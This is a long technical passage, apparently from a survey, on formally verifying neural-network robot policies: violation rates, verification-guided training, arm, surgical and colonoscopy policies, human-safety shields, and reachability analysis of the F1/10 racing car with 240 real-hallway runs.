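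The guarantee still allows 0.5% of each accepted box to be unsafe. If a robot made 1,000 decisions spread evenly over such a box, five could be unsafe. But when Marzari and colleagues ran ProVe on all 252 boxes accepted for one two-input network, they found violations in only two, and the unsafe part filled less than 0.05% of each.

ε-ProVe was also tested on navigation policies with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. For one policy, it took 61 seconds to find 545 safe boxes covering 64.7% of the region. Sampling a million random inputs took 0.6 seconds and gave an estimate of 67.6% safe. Computing the exact share is #P-hard, but sampling gives a good estimate almost instantly. The reason to use ε-ProVe is that it also provides the safe boxes, which a run-time shield can use.

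Plain sampling is much weaker at showing that a violation rate is zero. If violations fill one ten-millionth of the region, a million random inputs will miss all of them about 90% of the time. For another of the 22-input policies, ε-ProVe accepted the entire region as a single safe box, and Marzari and colleagues confirmed with a separate formal verifier that the region contained no violations.

### Exact and approximate methods compared

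In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare methods that locate a policy's unsafe inputs. PREMAP computes sound bounds on the unsafe region, while ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe give probabilistic guarantees. Coverage is the share of the unsafe region that a method finds. VCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and in Dubin's rejoin one simulated aircraft joins another in formation.

| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Time |
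|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

On VCAS, ε-ProVe was almost 10,000 times as fast as the exact method but missed a tenth of the unsafe region. Its results are good enough for ranking policies or choosing where to collect more training data, but not for treating everything outside the listed boxes as safe. The boxes PREMAP lists contain no errors, and the method took only 12 seconds longer on VCAS, so the case for probabilistic methods is strong only on harder tasks.

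α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl, both bound-propagation tools, scaled best in the survey on ordinary yes-or-no queries about reinforcement-learning policies. Many tools took similar amounts of time on the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex.

### Using the rate in training

A training algorithm could use the violation rate as a measure of how unsafe a policy is and try to lower it. ProVe is too slow to run at every step, so *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) estimates the rate by sampling. On ten navigation policies, 10,000 samples gave an average rate of 76.2% in 0.06 seconds, while ProVe gave 76.5% in about two and a half minutes.

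Their training method starts from hand-written properties such as "if an obstacle is close ahead, do not go forward". When the robot enters a situation that a property covers, the algorithm samples inputs from that property's whole region and subtracts from the reward the share of samples on which the policy picks the forbidden action. The penalty therefore covers a whole class of situations without the robot having to collide in each. After a collision, the algorithm also adds a property covering the inputs near that state.

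Hand-written properties miss some unsafe situations. In *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023) instead collect all the properties during training. After each collision, their method, CROP, defines a small box around the previous observation and forbids the action the robot took there. It merges similar boxes and discards them all at the start of each episode.

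Both studies used PPO, simulated TurtleBots and a test environment not used in training. They compared their methods with a fixed penalty per collision and with Lagrangian PPO, which adjusts the penalty to keep collisions under a limit. The two studies used different sensors, so their numbers are not comparable.

| Training method | Goals reached, Marchesini and colleagues | Collisions | Goals reached, Marzari and colleagues | Collisions |
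|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Penalty per collision | 6.4 | 25.5 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Violation penalty, hand-written properties | 7.7 | 17.9 | 8.2 | 84.9 |
| Violation penalty, collected properties | not tested | not tested | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

In the study by Marchesini and colleagues, the violation penalty led to 30% fewer collisions and 20% more goals reached than the penalty per collision. Compared with PPO without a penalty, it led to two thirds fewer collisions but 23% fewer goals reached. CROP improved less on the penalty per collision, reducing collisions from 2.4 to 1.8, a difference within the spread between runs. The paper also converts its lower violation rates into thousands of "fewer collisions", but those figures count sampled inputs on which the policy chose badly, most of which involved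 no actual collision, simulated or real.

The 84.9 is the most informative number in the table. Marzari and colleagues also used ProVe to check the policies against five hand-written properties. Policies trained with the hand-written penalty had lower total violations than those trained with the penalty per collision, 1.83 against 2.17 after training among moving obstacles and 1.89 against 2.58 among fixed ones. But in the new environment they collided 35 times as often. Marzari and colleagues do not explain the jump. Collisions did not end an episode, so the robot may have got stuck against obstacles and registered a collision at every step. Training also targeted much the same properties as the check, so low violations were weak evidence about the robot's other behaviour.

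Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, keep the usual penalties for unsafe behavior but change where training episodes start. Their method draws a box around the state before each collision and merges similar boxes. Each new episode starts inside one of these boxes with probability ε and at a random state otherwise, and ε shrinks during training. The robot therefore practices situations it got wrong, which random starts would rarely reproduce. Across hundreds of training runs on navigation, locomotion and power-grid tasks, the method improved performance and adherence to the desired behavior, which in navigation was avoiding collisions. They used formal verification only after training, to measure how often the navigation policy avoided collisions inside the stored boxes.

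Retraining on known faults may also move them to other inputs. Corsi and colleagues mapped the violating inputs of policies in a small grid world every 20 training updates. The unsafe regions shifted, although success hardly changed. ε-retrain partly allows for this because it keeps adding boxes and still uses random starts. Even so, a violation rate measured before the last update may not hold after it.

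### Volume and the inputs a robot meets

A violation rate weights every part of the region equally, while a robot encounters some inputs constantly and others never. For example, the forward property that Marchesini and colleagues used requires the central lidar reading to be at most 0.05 of the sensor's range and lets the other ten take any value from 0 to 1. At least one of those ten readings is also below 0.05 in 40% of the region's volume. All ten are above 0.5 in only 1/1,024 of the volume, although a robot gets such readings when it faces a single post in an open room.

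A beam that meets nothing within range reads exactly 1, and the set of inputs containing such a reading has zero volume. Some of the remaining volume consists of inputs that are physically impossible in a given building. For example, if every obstacle is a box at least half a meter wide, a beam cannot read 20 cm while its neighbors, 13° to either side, both read a full meter.

Suppose that 80% of a robot's encounters with an obstacle ahead are in the open part of this region and 20% in the cluttered part. Policy A errs only in clutter, while policy B errs mostly in the open. If errors are spread evenly within each part and every error causes a collision, the results are:

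| | Share of volume | Share of encounters | Policy A errs on | Policy B errs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.1% | 80% | 0% | 10% |
| Cluttered | 99.9% | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Violation rate | | | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Collisions per 100 encounters | | | 2.0 | 8.2 |

Policy B has a tenth of A's violation rate and four times its collisions. The example also contradicts a claim in the ProVe paper, that the violation rate is an upper bound on the real probability of failure. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli support the claim with the pole-balancing task Cartpole, where the violations lay among states that the policy rarely visited. That holds for some policies, but nothing guarantees it. What does hold is

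probability of error ≤ c × violation rate,

where c is the largest factor by which the robot meets any input more often than even sampling would. Here c is about 800, so the bound is useless for both policies, and for a real robot c is usually unknown.

A rate of exactly zero is the exception, because zero times any c is zero. A zero rate also covers readings of exactly 1. A network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so if the unwanted action clearly had the highest score on one input, it would also have the highest score on the inputs around it. Together those inputs have some volume, so the rate would be above zero.

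Two studies compare violation rates with collisions directly. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli studied six aircraft collision-avoidance networks. As the violation rate fell from about 50% to 5% across the networks, the estimated collision rate fell from 14.2% to 0.7%, with a correlation of 0.98. However, the researchers picked the six to span the range, which tends to raise a correlation. They also estimated collisions by comparing the networks' choices with the correct actions in a dataset of dangerous situations, so the estimate doesn't account for how often an aircraft would get into such situations.

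The evidence on robots comes from nine simulated navigation policies in the 2024 study by Corsi and colleagues, five trained with PPO and four with TD3. Their violation rates ranged from 0.8% to 6.5%, and they collided in 1% or 2% of ordinary runs. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.4, which is weak for nine policies, and the policy with the second-highest violation rate (4.5%) collided in only 1% of runs. Because the collision rates are so low and vary so little, the result does not rule out a stronger link.

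When Corsi and colleagues started the robot near inputs that ProVe had marked as violating, collision rates rose to between 12% and 34%. These rates correlate with the violation rate at 0.88 across the nine policies, but almost all of that correlation comes from the four TD3 policies. The five PPO policies show essentially no relation. The researchers also started four of the PPO policies near the violating inputs of the fifth, and those four policies' collision rates stayed between 1% and 3%, so a map of one policy's unsafe inputs is of little use for another, even when both have learned the same task.

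## Robot arms, grasping and surgical manipulation

A robot arm's policy can be as small as a wheeled robot's, and a verifier can check it in the same way. It is harder to write down what the arm must not do, because the positions of its links depend on its geometry as well as its joint angles, and most useful tasks require it to touch something.

### Joint limits on a Panda arm

Corsi and colleagues tested ProVe on a policy for the Panda, a commercial arm with seven joints. The policy moves the arm toward a target point using six of the joints, leaving out the last wrist joint, which matters only for grasping. Its nine inputs are the six joint angles and the target's three coordinates. Its 12 outputs are scores for turning each joint a small fixed amount in either direction, and the arm makes the turn with the highest score. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement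 Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020), used a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs and estimated the output bounds from samples, so its results, unlike ProVe's, were not proofs.

There are 12 properties, two per joint. If a joint is at one of its limits, the policy must not turn it further outward, wherever the other joints and the target are. Each precondition therefore fixes one input and leaves the other eight free.

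The ProVe paper plots the arm's safety only as a curve over training. Safety fell in the late stages, as it did for the TurtleBot. Marchesini's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives figures for each joint. It used the verifier Neurify on the same task, with limits of ±120° and steps of 2°, to compare two networks trained with Double DQN. The thesis modified the second network's training by having a hand-written controller supply some of the exploratory moves and by reducing the weight on distant rewards as the success rate rose.

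| Joint-limit property | Violation rate, standard training | Violation rate, modified training |
|---|---|---|
| First joint, right limit | 78.76% | 0.00% |
| Fourth joint, left limit | 68.33% | 0.50% |
| Average of the other ten | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.33% | 0.12% |

The overall average fell by a factor of 100, but all of the improvement came from two properties, and the modified network was no better on the other ten. The comparison involves only one network of each kind, so the two very high rates could be an accident of a single training run.

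The properties also leave a small gap because they apply only when a joint is exactly at its limit. A joint at 119° could still move past the limit to 121° in one step. This can't happen if every joint starts at an even number of degrees and moves in exact 2° steps. Otherwise, the precondition should cover the last 2° before the limit.

A joint limit is the easiest requirement to enforce without a proof, because the control software can block any step that would exceed the limit. Corsi and colleagues considered a more general check that searches the list of violating boxes before each move. The arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move 2°, and the search took less time than that for their policies. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search would have taken 1.02 seconds, about as long as 100 steps.

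Marchesini also ran a trained policy on a real Panda without further training and reported that it moved much as it had in simulation. The thesis shows one trajectory and does not report the number of runs, so it offers little evidence about how often the physical arm would violate a limit.

### The geometry in "do not hit the table"

Joint limits suit a network verifier because the joint angles are inputs to the network, but the table's position usually isn't an input. A hypothetical arm moves in a vertical plane, with its shoulder 0.3 m above a table and two links of 0.4 m each. The first link's angle above the horizontal is a, and the second link's angle relative to the first is b. The policy's inputs are a, b and the target's two coordinates. It scores four actions (Shoulder-up, Shoulder-down, Elbow-up and Elbow-down), each of which turns one joint by 2°.

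If the shoulder's lower limit is −45°, the joint-limit query is

P: −45° ≤ a < −43° and −120° ≤ b ≤ 120°, with the target anywhere in the workspace

Q: Shoulder-down scores at least as high as each of the other three actions.

The verifier needs only the network to answer this. For the table, it also needs the height of the hand,

h(a, b) = 0.3 + 0.4 sin a + 0.4 sin(a + b).

The query for a collision caused by the elbow is then

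P: h(a, b) ≥ 0 and h(a, b − 2°) < 0

Q: Elbow-down scores at least as high as each of the other three actions.

Only Q concerns the network's output. P contains the link lengths, mounting height and step size, none of which appear in the network's weights. With the shoulder at −30° and the elbow at 16.5°, the hand is 7 mm above the table, and one Elbow-down step would take it 7 mm below the surface. With the shoulder level, the same step leaves the hand 40 cm above the table. Mounting the arm 10 cm higher would make the first step safe too, without any change to the network. If the hand picks up a long screwdriver, poses that were safe may become unsafe.

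The sines also make P a curved strip of joint angles, whereas verifiers for ReLU networks generally expect linear constraints. An engineer can cover the strip with small boxes and check each one, but the boxes will include some harmless poses, so the engineer has to test any counterexample against the formula.

Once someone has supplied the geometry, the single-step checks can prove that the hand never reaches the table, which is more than they usually prove. If the corresponding queries for all four actions return UNSAT and the arm executes every step exactly, each step from a pose above the table ends in another pose above it. The shoulder limit keeps the elbow above the table too, since the elbow is still 1.7 cm above it at −45°.

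### Tissue retraction

Workspace limits are much easier to state when a policy moves the tip of an instrument directly and leaves the joint angles to other software. Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained such a policy for a simulated arm of the da Vinci surgical robot in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021). The instrument has to grasp the fat that covers a kidney and lift it to expose a tumor. The network receives eight numbers: whether the gripper is open or closed, the positions of the tip and its current target, and the distance between them. Along each axis, the policy can move the tip 0.5 mm forward or backward or leave it still.

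The researchers defined 11 properties, five for the approach to the tumor and six for the lifting phase. Each sets a limit on the tip's position in one direction. They trained one policy with PPO and a penalty for leaving the safe workspace or touching an organ, and another without the penalty. Their verifier works like ProVe.

| Property | Violation rate with penalty | Violation rate without penalty |
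|---|---|---|
| Approach, limit on the side of the spine | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, lower limit on the z-axis | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Average of the other nine | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 3.07% | 27.02% |

The penalty clearly helped and barely worsened the surgical result. The average score for how much of the tumor was visible was 0.41 with the penalty and 0.42 without it. But the average rate of 3.07% is a misleading measure of risk, because the highest rate is for the limit that protects the spinal column, where a collision could be among the most harmful. Pore and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the properties that matter most.

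The abstract says the formal analysis guarantees safety "with high confidence", but the table doesn't support this. Better evidence for the policy is that it rarely entered the states the verifier had marked as violating in 1,000 simulated episodes.

The spine limit could be satisfied. A policy trained with penalties for only three of the properties had a violation rate of zero on that limit, but it violated another approach limit on 100% of the region. Pore and colleagues did not train a large pool of policies and search it for one that satisfied every property, and they left tests on a synthetic phantom, an artificial model of the anatomy, to future work.

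### Colonoscopy

Two years later, an overlapping group did use verification to choose from a pool of trained policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer the tip of an endoscope through a simulated colon. The tip advances at 3 mm per second, and the policy turns it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight.

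The input is a camera image, which would normally be far too detailed for an exact check. Partly to make verification practical, the researchers divided the image into a 4×4 grid and gave the network only the average brightness of each square (16 numbers). The policies still reached the end of every simulated colon.

The wall of the colon reflects more light as the camera approaches it, so a bright area suggests a nearby wall. Each of the four properties describes an image in which the squares along one edge are bright (0.8 to 1) and the others are dark (0 to 0.6). The policy may choose any action except steering toward the bright edge.

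The group trained 5,000 policies and kept the best by success rate and number of collisions. It used the verifier VeriNet to check 300 policies trained with PPO and 300 trained with Lagrangian PPO, which here limited contact with the wall.

| Property | PPO policies that violate it, of 300 | Lagrangian PPO policies that violate it, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up toward a bright upper edge | 300 | 221 |
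| Do not steer down toward a bright lower edge | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left toward a bright left edge | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right toward a bright right edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

As with the TurtleBot, nearly all the policies performed well and nearly all failed verification. Every PPO policy violated the first property, perhaps because training rarely produced such images. For one of these policies, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 turned a safe action into an unsafe one.

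The proofs for the three successful policies cover four rather narrow sets of images. If any square has a brightness between 0.6 and 0.8, the image falls outside all four properties. Brightness probably changes gradually between a nearby wall and the dark passage ahead, so many images taken close to a wall would contain such a square. The properties also use brightness as a substitute for distance, but the relation between the two depends on the lighting and on how the tissue reflects it. Corsi and colleagues published results only from simulation and planned to test the policies under varying illumination and on a real robot later.

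### Why grasping networks remain unchecked

Nobody appears to have published a complete check of a vision-based grasping network. *Dex-Net 2.0* (2017) shows what such a check would involve. It trains a grasp-quality network that takes a depth image and a proposed grasp and estimates the probability that the grasp will succeed. The robot picks the grasp with the highest estimate from many candidates. Limits on collisions and the arm's reach are applied to the list of candidates separately from the network.

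Input size is part of the difficulty. Even a 32-by-32-pixel depth image has 1,024 values, compared with nine inputs for the Panda policy. Marzari notes in the thesis *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems* that current verification techniques often become computationally infeasible on modern architectures. A coarse grid like the one used for colonoscopy would not help much, because it would blur the edges and handles that the gripper has to find.

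Size is at most part of the explanation, since verifiers can handle large image classifiers. They usually check small changes to one given image, a precondition that is easy to write. A useful precondition for grasping would be something like "all depth images of a mug on a table", which simple bounds on pixel values can't describe.

The postcondition is even harder to specify, because a depth image does not determine whether a grasp will work. In navigation, a lidar reading that shows an obstacle close ahead is enough to establish that moving forward is wrong. But two mugs can produce identical depth images even if one is dry and the other oily, or one is empty and the other full. The network must give both the same score, so no property of its output can distinguish the grasp that holds from the one that slips. The result also depends on the hidden side of the object, the forces at each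 contact, and a sequence of steps in which the hand approaches, closes and lifts.

A verifier could still check a narrower property, such as whether small errors in the depth image can turn a low score into a high one. This check would be useful, but a network could pass it and still give consistently wrong scores. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) points out that formal verification of policies often depends on the network's architecture, the system model and the complexity of the states considered. Grasping is difficult in all three respects.

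Some research certifies grasps using mechanics and geometry. *Certified Grasping* (2019), which involves no neural network, considers flat polygonal objects held by point-like fingers. Its certificate requires that the fingers first trap the object within a bounded set of positions and then, as they close, leave it only one possible position. The proof therefore covers the approach to the object.

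*Grasp Execution Without a Planner* (2026) applies certificates to a controller for a robot hand. In a reference trial, the executed grasp kept 91% of its certified margin against disturbing forces. With a rule that rejected any grasp without a quality certificate, the controller lifted 45 objects, one fewer than without the rule, which seems a small loss. The guarantee applies only to the grasp and the controller. If a learned network proposed the grasps, such a controller could reject bad ones, but the network itself would remain unverified.

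Model checking and run-time monitoring are easy to mistake for network verification. Model checking, which Manganaris and colleagues describe in their survey, explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a program. Applied to grasping software, it could prove that the gripper never closes before the arm has reported its arrival, with the network treated as a component that returns an unspecified grasp. A run-time monitor evaluates each action or trajectory as the robot works. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, uses "verifier" for anything that evaluates a candidate in its context, where the candidate may be a short series of actions, a trajectory or a whole policy. A verifier in this sense can rank a robot's candidate actions without proving anything about its future ones.

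### Stopping an unverified arm before it touches a person

A proof can also cover a layer between the policy and the motors instead of the policy itself. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents such a layer for a simulated six-joint arm that shares a workbench with a person. The policy proposes new joint positions every 200 milliseconds, and the layer checks every 4 milliseconds whether the arm can still stop in time.

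For each proposal, the layer plans an intended trajectory toward the new position and a failsafe trajectory that brakes to a full stop along the same path. It also computes the space that any part of the person could occupy before the arm stops, and encloses the person and the moving arm in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. If no capsule of the arm intersects a capsule of the person, the motion is safe.

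The arm follows the intended trajectory for one more step only if both that step and a failsafe trajectory starting from its end pass the safety check. Otherwise, the arm follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so by induction it is never moving when it touches a person, whatever the policy proposes.

The faster the arm brakes, the closer it can work to a person. The layer assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an international safety standard. A joint turning at its maximum speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.23 seconds to stop under the failsafe limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). In that time, a hand could travel 45 cm. Under the gentler limits that Thumm and Althoff use for normal motion, stopping would take about 1.1 seconds, and the arm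 would have to allow for more than 2 m of human movement.

The proof also assumes that the sensors measure the person's joint positions within a known error, for example with a motion-capture system, and that the arm follows its planned trajectory exactly. Thumm and Althoff cite a method that allows for tracking errors but did not use it here. A person who moved an arm faster than 2 m/s could also touch the robot while it was still moving.

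The layer was tested in two simulated tasks, using a recording of a real person's movements. In the first, the target position was random. The moving arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the layer and in none with it. The arm reached the target about 65% of the time in both cases. With the layer, another 10% of episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which the guarantee permits, and the remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

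In the second task, the person always stood in the shortest path. The unprotected policy still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to reach the target reliably. With the layer, the policy learned to go around the person. Collisions end an episode, so preventing them gave the policy more chances to find the longer route.

The experiments produced no dangerous collisions, but the proof already rules these out when its assumptions hold, and a simulator can make them hold. The experiments therefore mainly show that the layer runs fast enough, at about half a millisecond per check, and does not ruin the policy's performance. All episodes used one recorded movement with small random shifts in position and timing, and Thumm and Althoff had not yet tried the method on a physical arm.

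Because the layer does not analyze the network, it would work equally well with a large vision-based policy or one retrained every night. It also accounts for the arm's geometry, which a check of the network alone does not. But its guarantee covers stopping before contact, and grasping and surgery require contact. A surgical instrument that stops while pulling on tissue is not necessarily safe, so the rule of stopping when in doubt would need a different definition of a safe state in surgery.

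## Proofs about whole trajectories, tested on a model racing car

The table example and Thumm and Althoff's stopping layer both rely on an induction argument in which every safe state leads only to other safe states. The same argument shows when checking single decisions is enough to prove that a robot stays safe.

### When one-step checks are enough

Suppose a verifier has proved that at each sensor reading y, the policy picks only from a set of permitted actions A(y). The robot will never collide if there is a set of states S with three properties:

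- Every starting state is in S.
- No state in S is a collision.
- From any state in S, and for any reading y that the real sensors could return there, every action in A(y) takes the real robot to a state in S.

Such a set is called an invariant set. The third condition depends on the network and also on the robot's dynamics, which determine where an action leads, and its sensors, which determine which readings the network receives.

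The usual single-step collision property does not provide an invariant set. It forbids an action at certain readings and allows any action at all others. For the TurtleBot, the natural choice of S is every position clear of obstacles. The robot can always turn on the spot, so this choice would work if the queries forbade every forward step that ends in a collision, but they leave out corners.

For a vehicle that can't stop, even a complete set of such queries would apply too late to prevent a crash. A car with 45 cm between its axles, a fixed throttle and a steering limit of 15° has a minimum turning radius of 0.45/tan 15°, or 1.68 m. If it is heading straight at a long wall 1 m away, it has not yet collided, but every steering command leads to a crash. S must therefore exclude that state and every other state from which a crash is unavoidable. A property that applies only when the wall is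 0.2 m away applies almost 1.5 m too late.

Finding S is usually the hardest part. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2024) uses invariants to prove safety over an infinite time horizon. Splitting the check into smaller ones cut the verification time in its case studies from hours, or a timeout, to seconds. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mandal, 2024) uses certificates, which are functions of the state that imply safety or progress if they behave in a required way along every trajectory. A network verifier checks the certificates and the policy together. In a case study, a sequence of certificates proved that a spacecraft with a DRL policy reaches its goal and avoids unsafe behavior. Certificates are often neural networks too, and Marzari and colleagues point out that verifying a learned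 certificate is a problem in its own right.

### Reachability analysis and its growing error

Without an invariant set, reachability analysis may still prove safety for a limited time. It starts with the set of all starting states and computes a set containing every sensor reading possible in those states, then one containing every action the network could choose, and then one containing every state the robot could be in at the next decision. It repeats these steps until the time limit is reached. If none of the sets contains a collision, no trajectory of the modeled robot collides in that time. If one does, the analysis can't determine whether a collision is possible, as with any outer approximation.

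The approximation error carries over to the next step, where it can grow. Suppose a car is up to 10 cm to either side of a hallway's center line, and at each step the policy moves it halfway back to the center. The true range shrinks from ±10 cm to ±5 cm after one step. Interval arithmetic adds the ±10 cm offset to the ±5 cm correction and gets ±15 cm, because it does not account for the correction always opposing the offset. After ten steps, the true range is ±0.01 cm, but the computed range is ±577 cm, which is wider than most hallways.

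One remedy is to split the starting range. With 100 pieces, each 2 mm wide, the computed range after ten steps stays within 6 cm of the correct position, but the analysis has to run 100 times.

Another remedy is to use Taylor models to track how the correction depends on the offset. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) defines a Taylor model as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. If the offset is 10z, with z between −1 and 1, the correction is −5z and their sum is exactly 5z. Real networks and vehicles are not linear, so some error remains at each step. Multiplying two Taylor models also multiplies the error of each by the range of the other.

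Many tools use one kind of set to analyze the network and another to analyze the robot's motion. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022) explain in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* that converting between the two loses information about dependence in every control cycle, so the error accumulates quickly.

In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) avoid that conversion by keeping the linear part of each set throughout, but the error still grows. They compared their computed sets for a simulated quadrotor with the regions that sampled trajectories filled. For a neural network controller, the median computed volume was 1.9 times the sampled volume at their usual horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. The second figure excludes the 42% of trajectories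 whose computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

### The car, its lidar and its controllers

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, used reachability analysis on the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, and then drove the real car with the same controllers. The course is a square of hallways with right-angle turns. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) had already presented closed-loop proofs for a robot steered by a network that processes lidar data, but that robot's lidar kept a fixed orientation, while the F1/10's lidar turns with the car.

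The model of the car's motion is a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. The state consists of the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ:

dx/dt = v cos θ

dy/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 × (0.2(u − 4) − v)

dθ/dt = v tan δ / 0.45

Here u is the throttle and δ is the steering angle. Ivanov and colleagues fitted the constants to the real car and left out sideways slip, which is small at low speed. They fixed the throttle at 16, so the speed settles at 2.4 m/s. The network sets only the steering angle, between −15° and 15°, ten times per second. At full speed, the car travels 24 cm between steering updates.

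A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. The model gives each ray's reading as

d / cos φ,

where d is the car's perpendicular distance to the wall that the ray hits and φ is the angle between the ray and that perpendicular. Readings stop at 5 m because the real unit was unreliable beyond that.

This simple formula is hard to analyze when the heading is uncertain. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), which reuses one of the controllers, gives the hallway width as 1.5 m. From the middle of the hallway, a ray that meets the wall at 10° measures 4.32 m. If the car turns by 1°, the measurement becomes 4.79 m or 3.93 m. The same turn changes the measurement of a ray perpendicular to the wall by about a tenth of a millimeter.

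Corners add a second difficulty because up to four walls are within view, and a small uncertainty in the car's position can make it unclear which wall a ray hits. The analysis must then follow each possibility separately. Ivanov and colleagues state that the complexity grows exponentially with the number of rays.

They trained networks on 21, 41 or 61 of the rays with two algorithms. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains one network, the critic, to estimate future reward and another, the actor, to choose the action. Only the actor drives the car. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) uses two critics to make training more stable. The reward for each step without a crash was

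10 − 0.05δ²,

with δ in degrees, and a crash cost 100 points. Steering at the full 15° costs 11.25 points, more than the step earns, so the network learns to steer gently on the straights. The penalty did not apply in turns. Ivanov and colleagues included it partly because smooth policies are easier to verify.

### What Verisig proved

The property is that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during the next seven seconds. Seven seconds covers 70 steering decisions and is long enough for the car to reach top speed, take one corner and get about halfway down the next hallway.

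The researchers used Verisig because none of the other tools they considered could represent the lidar model. Verisig rewrites the network as a hybrid system, which combines continuous change with sudden switches. It can do this for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which solves a simple differential equation. All the networks therefore use tanh instead of ReLU. Verisig joins the rewritten network to the models of the car and the lidar and passes the whole system to Flow*, a reachability tool that computes with Taylor models.

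This method, closed-loop reachability, checks the network only on the readings that the lidar model produces along the computed trajectories. It gives no counterexample when a proof fails, so a failed proof does not show whether the property holds.

Ivanov and colleagues cut the starting range into pieces 0.5 cm wide. If the proof failed, they tried 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm, and they gave up after ten hours at the smallest size.

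| Algorithm | Lidar rays | Units in each of two hidden layers | Controllers verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 21 | 64 | 2 of 3 |
| DDPG | 21 | 128 | 0 of 3 |
| TD3 | 21 | 64 | 3 of 3 |
| TD3 | 21 | 128 | 2 of 3 |
| TD3 | 41 | 64 | 1 of 1, except for 2% of the starting range |
| TD3 | 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 |
| TD3 | 61 | 64 and 128 | 0 of 2 |

The third of the larger 21-ray TD3 controllers failed because the software crashed. For the 41-ray controller, two of the 100 pieces were still running after 24 hours, when the researchers stopped them. The other 98 took an average of 3.3 hours each, or about 13 days of processor time in total. The practical limit was therefore around 40 of the 1,081 rays.

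The models of the car and especially the lidar took most of the verification time. The network accounted for roughly 10% (between 5% and 12%, depending on the controller), so even an instantaneous network verifier would have saved at most 12%. Network size was also a poor guide to difficulty. Among the verified 21-ray TD3 controllers, the larger networks were faster to verify, taking 197 and 355 seconds per piece, compared with 553 to 853 for the smaller ones. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a large, smooth network may be easier to verify than a small, sensitive one.

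### 240 runs in a real hallway

The researchers then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers in a real hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each controller made ten seven-second runs in each of two conditions, and a run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall.

The real hallway had reflective surfaces, which the model did not include. When a surface deflects a lidar ray, the car's reading suggests there is no obstacle in that direction. With most of these surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, compared with 76 of 120 when they were left uncovered.

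Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was "strongly correlated" with safe performance in the covered hallway. They did not publish a comparison between the verified controllers and the others. The comparison below uses groupings and totals calculated for this reference from their two sets of results.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
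| All verified (7) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| All others (5) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG, others (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, other (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the covered hallway, the verified controllers were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. The researchers argue that crashes were rare and spread evenly across the networks, which suggests that the lidar model is fairly accurate when nothing reflects the rays. That is a fair conclusion about the model, but verification did not predict which controllers would be safer.

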